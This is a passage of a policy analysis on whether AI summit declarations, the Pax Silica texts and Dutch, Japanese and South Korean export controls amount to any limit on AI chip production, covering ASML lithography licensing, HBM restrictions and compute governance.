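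The Dutch government has plans for more European computing power but is reluctant to pay for the largest facilities. It supports a publicly funded "AI factory" in Groningen, which gives companies and researchers access to a supercomputer and expertise. For the much larger "gigafactories" that the EU wants, it prefers projects that private investors finance in full. It has also considered working with other countries on alternatives to American and Chinese AI, and named Japan and South Korea as possible partners.

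Under the strategy, the Dutch government plans to explore "compute governance" with like-minded countries. The term generally means overseeing AI through the computing power it uses, for example by requiring data centres to report very large training runs. The government does not define the term, but it describes the aim as responsible use and oversight of powerful AI infrastructure, to limit the risks of misuse and escalation.

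That wording concerns how people use computing power, which the European and Korean thresholds also regulate. It does not suggest limiting chip production, and another part of the strategy calls for more semiconductor production capacity in Europe. The Dutch government could help Europe make more chips and, without contradiction, ask the operators of the largest data centres to report how they use them.

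The plan is only an intention, with no date, named partners or proposed rule. It still goes further than Japan's July plan, which discusses computing power almost entirely as something the country needs more of. The Netherlands would also have more leverage in such talks than most governments, because the companies that build the largest data centres depend on chips made with Dutch machines.

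## What the texts say about compute and hardware

The summit texts do not reflect the Dutch interest in compute governance. Governments mentioned computing power or hardware in several of them, but only because they wanted AI to use less energy or be available to more people. They never proposed limits on how many AI chips anyone may make, stockpile or use.

### The passages on chips, infrastructure and resources

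The Bletchley Declaration, as the UK government published it, has no passage on hardware. Its closest reference is to "the acceleration of investment in technology", which it lists as one reason why understanding the risks was urgent. The next day's safety-testing statement has nothing on hardware either. The other five texts contain the following passages, some of which cover computing power only if read broadly.

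| Text | Wording or subject | What governments wrote | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, paragraph 6 | "technology and infrastructure" | Policy frameworks should promote environmentally sustainable development and use | Efficiency |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2.4 | "shared technical resources" | Institutes may set them up for AI safety science | Access |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2.3 | "AI-related resources" | Ministers are committed to easier access for small firms, researchers and others | Access |
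| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2.4 | "low-power AI chips" and data centres | Ministers encourage companies to choose efficient ones | Efficiency |
| Paris Statement | Computing power | One of the things a public-interest platform will support | Access |
| Paris Statement | "hardware, infrastructure, models" | Sharing knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable AI systems | Efficiency |
| New Delhi Declaration | "AI resources" | Endorsers recognise the importance of affordability and access | Access |
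| New Delhi Declaration | "AI research infrastructure" | Endorsers recognise that more of it can help science | Access |
| New Delhi Declaration | Energy, infrastructure and natural resources | Endorsers stress energy-efficient AI and take note of a playbook | Efficiency |

The phrase "low-power AI chips" is the only mention of chips in any of the seven texts. A low-power chip does the same calculations with less electricity. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit encouraged companies to use such chips, but using them can increase total computing power. For example, a data centre with a 100-megawatt power supply can run 100,000 accelerators if each needs one kilowatt, including cooling. If the operator follows the ministers' advice and switches to accelerators that do the same work with half the power, it can run 200,000 and double its compute without a larger grid connection.

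The Seoul Declaration calls for sustainable infrastructure "throughout the life-cycle of commercially and publicly available AI systems". That would include a data centre running a public chatbot, but arguably not one used only for a company's internal models.

The Statement of Intent has the only passage that connects technical resources to safety. It mentions "shared technical resources" without explaining what they would be. They could be software, or a cluster of accelerators on which several institutes run their tests. The Japanese and South Korean institutes could, for example, rent a cluster together. According to the UK government's chair's summary, some participants at Bletchley likewise considered access to resources such as data and compute among the most critical enablers of AI safety, and thought safety researchers needed more compute.

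The Paris declaration also supports more hardware, provided it is sustainable. If governments acted on its sentence about investment, suppliers such as ASML would probably gain customers.

The New Delhi Declaration contains neither "chip" nor "compute", but the hosts clearly had compute in mind. An issue note in the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), which invited governments to help prepare the summit, lists compute first among the "foundational AI resources", followed by datasets, models and skilled people. The note warns that the concentration of these resources could marginalise many countries, and suggests sharing compute hubs and distributing facilities more widely. The Carnegie Endowment describes a related outcome of the summit, a platform called MAITRI that is meant to give countries access to the building blocks of AI so that they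 don't each have to start from scratch. India therefore sought to address concentration by adding compute elsewhere rather than reducing it where it is already plentiful.

The declaration's passage on energy refers to the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), which India and France led. The playbook, which is much more detailed than the declaration, forecasts that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their current use and roughly as much as Japan consumes in a year. It says growth is constrained by a shortage of clean, reliable power and by the practice of building data centres near users and network connections even where water is scarce.

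The playbook's solutions include more efficient models, cleaner electricity and the reuse of waste heat. It also recommends "demand-responsive operations", or adjusting a data centre's electricity use to suit the grid. For example, an operator might postpone a training run for a few hours when households need the power. This recommendation is the closest that any material connected to the summits comes to limiting the use of chips. But its purpose is to protect the electricity supply, and the operator can do the work later. The working group took growth for granted, writing that the question is "no longer whether AI will scale, but how". The endorsers of the declaration only took note of the playbook as a "reference resource".

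### Whether the texts imply a duty to limit chips

A supporter of a cap on chip production could still argue that governments have implicitly accepted one. The best basis for this argument is the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risk. They accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and better chips are one of the main reasons it is advancing, as Sunak said shortly before the summit. On this argument, if testing and safeguards are not enough, limiting chips becomes an appropriate way to act, and a government that supplies essential equipment but refuses to help would be breaking its commitment.

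The word "act" is broad, and nothing in the declaration rules out action on hardware. The Dutch government could fairly say it was acting on the Bletchley Declaration if it restricted sales of EUV machines because it feared a catastrophe. It could say the same if it left sales alone and paid for more model testing. The words "as appropriate" allow both choices, so the clause does not oblige a government to make either.

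The rest of the declaration is also about models. Its list of national policies contains nothing on hardware, and its clause on responsibility addresses "actors developing frontier AI capabilities", which hardly describes a maker of lithography machines. A broader sentence says that "All actors have a role to play" in AI safety, including companies. This presumably covers chip suppliers, but the sentence says only that they will need to work with governments, academia and others.

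Supporters of a cap can cite more from the Seoul ministers' statement. The ministers called it "imperative" to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks, and recognised a need for "empirically grounded, proactive measures". They also repeatedly mentioned risks from the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier AI. Development includes training, and training a frontier model requires a large number of accelerators. On this reading, a framework for managing the risks of development would have to cover accelerators too.

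The ministers were writing about the development of "frontier AI models or systems", not chips. A government can manage the risks of developing a model by regulating the training run, for instance by requiring the developer to report it. The rule could depend on the amount of compute, as the Korean and European thresholds do. Accelerators pose none of the dangers the ministers described until someone trains or runs a model on them.

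Suppose an investor builds a Dutch data centre with 100,000 accelerators. Before anyone trains a model there, the ministers' statement gives the Dutch government nothing to manage. If a company then develops a frontier model there and sells it in Amsterdam, the government has a role in managing the model's risks and, if those risks could be severe, in promoting outside evaluations. Neither role depends on how many accelerators the data centre has or who made them.

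The glossary in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government wrote to introduce the first summit to participants and the public, defines an AI system as software. The ministers in Seoul did not adopt that glossary, so they may have meant "system" to include the hardware it runs on. Even then, the clause would cover processors only as part of a frontier system, not a factory's total output.

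The phrase "proactive measures" has a similar limit. The ministers wanted measures "with regard to capabilities that could result in severe risks", and their examples elsewhere in the statement are things a model can do, such as helping a terrorist make a weapon. The UK government also described the planned thresholds in terms of "model capabilities". The ministers' list of criteria for assessing risk ends with "other relevant risk factors", so a government could consider training compute, but it would do so as part of assessing a model.

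The clauses on access do not forbid a cap on accelerator production, though they would give a government a reason to decide who gets the chips. The Seoul ministers were "committed" to helping small firms and universities obtain AI resources, and opponents could argue that this rules out any cap, because a cap would make accelerators scarcer and more expensive. But governments could combine a cap with rationing. To use invented numbers, if they limited production to one million accelerators a year and reserved 5% for universities and small firms, those buyers would get 50,000, which might be more than they could buy now in competition with the largest developers.

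### Possible reasons for leaving out limits

The agenda is the best-documented explanation, at least for Bletchley. The UK government set five objectives for the summit, including a shared understanding of frontier risk, safety measures for individual organisations and joint research on evaluating models. The government focused on misuse and loss of control. It said the risks are hard to predict because of how an AI system is designed, used and trained on data, but did not mention computing power. Officials preparing for this agenda would have had little reason to draft a clause on chips.

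Even so, the participants discussed strong measures. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. The summary of that session says it may be suitable to consider "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier development. It adds that governments might need "new incentives and levers" to do this, and that success would depend on stopping "bad actors" from getting around the rules.

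Hardware would have been an obvious candidate for such a lever, because a few companies make the essential equipment and a large shipment of machines is harder to hide than software. The summary does not mention hardware, and none of the eight more ambitious policies in the chair's summary of the whole summit concerns it. The narrow agenda explains why officials might not have arrived with a proposal on chips, but not why nobody seems to have raised one once the discussion turned to a pause.

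China's presence is another possible reason. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published shortly before the summit, noted that the United States had just tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips, a move aimed at China. A clause about limiting chips would have brought that dispute into a meeting where the UK wanted both countries to sign the same text. Vice Minister Wu insisted on equal rights to develop AI, which suggests that China would have objected to such a clause.

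This explanation fits the Bletchley Declaration but fits the later texts less well. Chinese officials attended both days at Bletchley, but the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks, according to a commentary in the South China Morning Post. China was not part of the UK government's safety-testing statement or the Seoul Declaration and its annex, yet those texts contain no limits on chips either. The leaders may have avoided the subject to keep China involved later, in which case its absence did not change what they wrote. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session in Seoul, so it could have influenced the text from that session without signing it.

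Such an omission is hard to interpret. In May 2026, for example, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI governance but did not discuss chip export controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to China's growing self-sufficiency, which had made relief from the controls less urgent. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that the subject was too sensitive to discuss.

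Governments may also have kept AI safety and chip controls apart because different ministries handle them, but the evidence for this is thin. The UK chair's summary refers to "Digital Ministers", and Japan published the Seoul ministers' statement on the website of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, while its trade ministry administers export controls. The United States is a counterexample, because its Commerce Department was responsible for both chip export controls and the new American safety institute, and Commerce Secretary Raimondo represented the country at Bletchley. The presidents and prime ministers who adopted the Seoul Declaration could also have overruled any division between ministries.

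Commercial interest is also a plausible reason for leaving hardware out of the texts. A production cap would reduce the potential sales of ASML, SK Hynix, Samsung and many Japanese suppliers, and their countries would lose tax revenue and jobs. The United States has a commercial interest too, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that American officials in New Delhi promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models. But that is weak evidence of what the United States wanted in 2023, when it was restricting its own companies' sales to China. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted some exports of chipmaking equipment that year, so all three governments were willing to give up sales for security. No published record shows Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands asking to leave hardware out of a summit text.

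At the later summits, demand for AI may matter more than the interests of chip suppliers. Most signatories in Paris and New Delhi had very little compute and no chip industry to protect. A government whose universities cannot get enough accelerators has little reason to support a limit on making them.

The published record does not show which of these reasons counted most, and they may all have played some part. It also contains no sign that any government proposed a limit on chips at any of the summits, or that another government rejected one. The declarations are therefore not evidence that Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands accepted a cap, refused one, or promised not to restrict chip production.

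## Chip agreements and export controls the three countries have accepted

Outside the AI summits, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have agreed to texts and rules that deal directly with chips. All three have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on the supply chains behind AI, which is no more binding than the summit texts. Their export laws make it an offence for a company to ship certain goods abroad without a licence.

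### How the three countries joined Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the declaration that day. A day earlier, in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), Japan had promised to work with the United States on the initiative.

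The Netherlands attended the meeting but did not sign, as The Korea Times (2025) reported, although the Elcano Royal Institute counts it among the founding members. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 24 June 2026. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government gave mainly economic reasons, such as jobs, investment and the country's leading role in the chip industry. (The page dates the announcement to 23 July, evidently a slip for 23 June.)

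The European Commission signed for the EU in the same week, according to its news item *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands has accepted the Pax Silica declaration both in its own name and through the EU, as it did with the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul Declaration, by contrast, names the EU but not the Netherlands. Ten new signatories that week brought the membership to 24, according to IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

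### The clauses of the Pax Silica Declaration

Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, describes the declaration as non-binding, which fits its wording. The declaration has no deadlines, no provision for ratification and no procedure for checking what signatories do, and it uses the word "commitment" only for broad aims such as prosperity.

| Subject | Signatories' wording | Grade |
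|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply chains | "recognize" that they are indispensable | Recognition |
| Partnerships on chips, AI models, minerals and energy | "encourage efforts" | Intention |
| Access to AI technology for trusted partners | "will endeavor to provide" | Intention |
| Overcapacity and dumping | "believe that coordination is essential" | Recognition |
| Protection of sensitive technologies | "understand the importance of cooperation" | Recognition |
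| Action against non-market practices | "intend to" cooperate further, "as appropriate" | Intention |
| Networks and data centres | "seek to build and deploy" trusted ones | Intention |

The declaration lists "compute and semiconductors" among the fields for partnership, so it covers AI hardware more directly than any summit text. The signatories wanted to attract private investment to these fields. The Dutch government would be acting on the clause if it helped ASML expand its factory.

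The signatories aimed to make supply more secure by reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers. Japan, for example, could pay for a rare-earth refinery in Australia. The signatories did not define "excessive", so each government can decide which foreign supplies it relies on too much.

The members also did not define "trusted partners", although they wanted suppliers "committed to fair market practices". Their promise to "endeavor" to give such partners access to the full range of AI technology is weak, but it supports wider distribution of chips among the members. A South Korean company could still refuse another member's order because its memory chips were sold out.

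The clause on sensitive technologies comes closest to export controls. The signatories recognised the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" to protect these technologies from undue access or control. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own list of controlled goods, so the Netherlands could sign without accepting American rules for ASML.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a harsher version of the declaration, possibly an earlier draft, in which governments would protect technology from "countries or entities of concern" and build "only" trusted networks. Neither phrase is in the text that Japan's foreign ministry published, and the Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same milder wording. The adopted version therefore gives governments more freedom to decide whom to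 exclude.

When the Carnegie Endowment examined Pax Silica in March 2026, joining it brought no licensing requirements. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a later and fairly sympathetic analysis by Bean, found few tangible results and noted that critics considered the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States.

PaxPass, one of the projects, combines cargo checks with faster customs clearance for trusted shipments. The United States has put $50 million into it, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Bean suggests that PaxPass's tracking data could also help customs officers enforce export controls on AI chips.

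### Why "overcapacity" does not mean too many AI chips

The signatories' complaint of "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices" is about trade, though supporters of a cap on chip production might read it as agreement that the world can have too many chips.

Overcapacity means that factories can make much more of a product than customers will buy at a price that covers the cost. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than it costs to make, or for less than at home. Suppose a simple chip costs $1 to make, and a subsidised company exports it for 70 cents. Its unsubsidised competitors lose money and may close, after which their former customers depend on the subsidised supplier. (These prices are invented.)

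The stated purpose of the sentence in the declaration is to protect private investment and preserve a level playing field for "innovation and growth". The usual remedies are tariffs and subsidies for domestic factories. In December 2025, for example, the US government announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors from June 2027. A tariff makes imported chips more expensive but does not limit how many chips other countries' factories produce, and may encourage them to produce more.

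Asia Times reads the declaration as clearly aimed at China, although the text does not mention China. This is convincing because the United States has long accused China of subsidising surplus production. But concern about cheap surplus chips gives a government no reason to include AI accelerators, which are in short supply.

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest a government has come to a numerical limit on AI chips. It would have limited most countries to importing roughly 50,000 H100-type accelerators each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were among 18 close partners exempt from this quota. The US government abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

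Even this rule would have restricted where chips went without capping production. Nvidia could have sold an unlimited number in the United States and the 18 partner countries. The Carnegie Endowment calls Pax Silica a "volte-face" from that approach because its members promise to try to widen access to AI technology.

### The June 2026 statement on AI regulation

The second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, produced a further text that does deal with AI rules, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Japan's foreign ministry also published it. In the statement, governments "aim to champion" a "pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation". They also supported policies that promote investment.

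These are broad intentions, and the statement contains no request to repeal a law or reject a new one. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the governments did not write that strict rules are always bad for growth. South Korea could keep its duties for developers above 10^26 FLOP and argue that they make AI "secure and trusted", words the statement uses approvingly.

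The June statement still has a very different emphasis from Seoul, where ministers discussed models that might help terrorists or evade human oversight. It does not mention such dangers, and it uses "test" only when saying that companies and citizens should be able to test, deploy and scale up AI. The governments also planned to help develop "trusted semiconductor ecosystems" and expand access to compute, which suggests they favoured more chips.

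Japan signed the Pax Silica Summit joint statement and is one of 35 signatories, according to its foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). South Korea and the Netherlands very probably signed too, though the evidence is less direct. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all Pax Silica members signed, which would include both countries. Ahn's *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that South Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, attended the summit that adopted the statement.

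The Dutch government signed but still supported stricter rules. Less than three months later, its prime minister joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. A Dutch official could defend both positions by arguing that businesses will not adopt AI they consider dangerous.

In August, the United States drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework, as Stanciuc reported for The Next Web. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the June statement contains such a condition. If the Netherlands joined a Chinese initiative, the United States might object or withhold cooperation, but the Dutch would not have breached either document.

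### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026, the United States and nine other governments signed another Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Japan and South Korea signed it, but the Netherlands did not, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网 cited a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within days (*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026).

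The San Francisco Declaration clarifies the clause on protecting "sensitive technologies", a term the original declaration did not define. It uses the term for software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the components, raw materials and methods needed to produce them. That would cover a Dutch lithography machine, Japanese photoresist and the know-how behind South Korean memory. The declaration also covers infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

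Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that the signatories had agreed to treat the security of these assets as a shared responsibility. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of technology. But 观察者网 reports that the signatories did not adopt a common control list or a binding system of joint export limits on China. Some EU members still worried that the American proposals were too broad and could restrict Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy.

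Japan signed the San Francisco text within about a week of joining the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which covers the evaluation of frontier models. The Paris Declaration states that frontier models "transcend national borders" in their development and impact, according to the Dutch government's copy. The San Francisco text makes a similar argument about supply chains. Japan therefore accepted international cooperation on both models and chips that month, but in separate agreements with different partners.

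### Dutch licences for lithography machines

Dutch law requires ASML to get a government licence to export its most advanced lithography machines to any destination outside the EU, and makes it an offence to ship them without one. The rules have mainly affected China.

EUV machines, the most advanced type, already needed an export licence before the AI summits. ASML has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it. The newer dispute is about immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print finer patterns by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

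An immersion machine cannot print the smallest features of an advanced chip in one exposure. A factory can print them by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, a method called multiple patterning. Each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the previous one, or the circuit fails. The Dutch controls therefore define which machines they cover by alignment error, known as overlay, as well as by resolution.

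| Date the rule took effect | Equipment that needs a Dutch licence |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and some equipment for depositing thin layers on wafers |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres |
| 1 April 2025 | More types of equipment for measuring and inspecting chips |

The second step extended the controls to two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States had already restricted their sale to certain Chinese factories, so the change partly moved decisions about Dutch machines from the US government to the Dutch government. Since November 2025, the EU's common control list has also included advanced chipmaking equipment, which brings other member states' rules closer to the Dutch ones.

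When the Dutch government announced the controls in March 2023, it said its aims were to keep Dutch products out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve the country's technological lead. It did not mention the risk of losing control of an AI system. The announcement came eight months before the Bletchley summit, so the summits cannot have caused it.

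A licence requirement also differs from a ban because officials judge each sale by the buyer, the machine and the likely use. They can approve a sale to a factory in Taiwan and refuse a similar one to a factory in China. They can also withdraw a licence after granting it, as the Dutch government partly did at the end of 2023 with a licence for ASML's shipments to China.

### The MATCH Act and ASML's sales to China

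Members of the US Congress have proposed tighter limits in the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would press allied governments to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If those governments did not, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign companies' machines. The main issue for ASML is the immersion machines it is still allowed to sell to Chinese customers and the servicing of machines already in China.

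The United States claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. These can include machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which gets their light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. If ASML ignored an American order, it would risk losing those parts and facing penalties in a country where some of its largest customers have factories.

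A good argument for a common rule is that restrictions by the United States alone would cost American companies sales without slowing the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC down much. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that SMIC had made without EUV machines, probably by multiple patterning on immersion machines. If the United States stops its companies from supplying SMIC but the Netherlands and Japan do not, SMIC can buy more from Dutch and Japanese companies.

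The Netherlands has a lot to lose from restricting exports to China, which accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. Losing that market could also give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own lithography machines. The American position is not entirely consistent, since the United States has approved sales of some high-end Nvidia chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*). A Dutch minister may reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines to China while Nvidia sells accelerators there.

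The Netherlands joined Pax Silica despite a dispute with the United States over ASML's exports to China. Sterling (2026), in *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute*, reported for Reuters that the dispute was still unresolved when the Dutch announced their decision. Sterling described the decision as an important diplomatic win for the United States, but nothing in the Pax Silica declaration obliges the Netherlands to support the MATCH Act. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe weakens its bargaining position by having no cohesive chip policy, which may make it harder for the Dutch to resist American pressure alone.

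### Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the first new Dutch controls took effect. Japan's controls cover more stages of production than the Dutch ones: cleaning wafers, depositing thin layers, heating, lithography, etching and inspection. The list includes the photoresist machines that factories use alongside EUV lithography. Tokyo Electron, which makes these machines, is among the companies affected.

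Under Japan's rules, companies can use a simplified licence to export to 42 countries and territories, including South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual approval for others. The rules do not name China, but it is in the second group. A Japanese supplier can therefore deliver the same machine much more easily to a South Korean factory than to a Chinese one.

Japan's trade ministry said the aim was to prevent military use of the equipment. Japan has since extended its controls to other technology, such as certain electron microscopes for examining chips. An exporter that deliberately evades the licensing rules can face criminal charges, whereas Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties, even for the developer of a dangerous model.

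A 2019 dispute with South Korea gives some idea of how powerful Japanese export licensing can be. That July, Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed for chips and displays, including photoresist for EUV lithography. Suppliers had to apply for individual licences, which could take about 90 days. South Korean companies searched urgently for other sources, and their government paid for domestic alternatives, but chip production did not stop. Japan removed the restrictions in March 2023, after relations had improved.

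Japan gave security reasons for its 2019 export controls on chip materials, while South Korea saw them as retaliation in a dispute over wartime forced labour. Neither government was trying to reduce the world's supply of chips. The episode shows that Japan can slow the supply of these materials within days and without a new law, though South Korean companies found ways to keep producing.

### South Korea's controls and American rules for its memory

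South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires companies to get a permit to export "strategic items", which are goods and technology with possible military uses. Its list of these items largely follows international arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on which sensitive goods to control. More than 40 countries take part in it, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea did not adopt a list like the Dutch and Japanese ones in 2023.

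A separate South Korean law protects "national core technologies", including important methods for designing and making memory chips. Companies that developed such a technology with government funding need approval before transferring it abroad, and companies that developed one without it must report the transfer in advance. Since July 2025, the maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad has been 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million), over 200 times the fine for ignoring an order under the AI Basic Act.

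The law mainly protects technical knowledge. An engineer who gave a Chinese competitor the production recipe for advanced memory could go to prison, but SK Hynix can sell finished memory to Nvidia without disclosing the recipe.

The most important limits on South Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China come from the United States. In December 2024, the US government began restricting exports of advanced HBM to China, including foreign products made with American technology. South Korea has more than 80% of the world HBM market, and the rule covers memory from SK Hynix and Samsung.

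Both companies also have memory factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025, the US government said it would withdraw the companies' open-ended permission to import it. The government planned to license the equipment the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. It later approved annual licences for 2026.

This policy comes closer to a production limit than anything in Pax Silica or the three countries' own controls, because it restricts how much particular factories can grow. But it applies only in China, and Samsung can build a larger factory in South Korea or Texas, so the policy affects where new capacity is built but not the world total.

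### How export controls differ from the summit texts and from a cap

The governments use each instrument for a different purpose, even when the subjects overlap.

| | Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit texts | Pax Silica texts | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand AI's risks and spread its benefits | Secure supplies, encourage growth and protect technology | Keep technology from military and other unwanted uses |
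| Legal force | Political only | Political only | Binding, with penalties |
| Main target | AI models and their developers | Supply chains and investors | Exporters of listed goods and technology |
| Effect on total chip output | No limit | Encourages more production | No direct limit |

Export controls can still affect total output indirectly. Suppose a company makes 100 machines a year and had planned to sell 30 of them to China, but its government refuses the export licences. If factories in Taiwan and the United States buy those 30 instead, the company still sells 100, and the extra chips are made there rather than in China. If nobody else wants them, the company sells only 70 and fewer factories can expand. Even then, the government has not limited how many machines the company can make, so it can make more the following year if it finds other buyers.

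The first outcome is more likely for EUV machines, because ASML cannot make enough to meet demand. It is less certain for older immersion machines. Chinese factories buy many of these to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

A government that wanted to cap the number of AI chips could reuse parts of this export control system. Dutch and Japanese officials already know which chipmaking machines matter, who makes them and which companies want to buy them. According to Middle East AI News, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has proposed a system for verifying the location and authorised use of advanced American chips. This could help officials find diverted chips, but a cap would also require them to count chips as they leave the factory.

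Export licensing alone would not be enough to limit total chip production, because it applies only when goods or technology leave a territory. Japan can use it to stop Tokyo Electron from shipping a machine to China, but not from delivering one to a chip factory in Japan. Similarly, South Korean export licences do not cover Samsung's production of HBM in South Korea, and Dutch ones do not cover ASML's deliveries to a factory in Germany. To limit total production, the three governments would need new powers over domestic sales or factory output, as well as cooperation from Taiwan and the United States.
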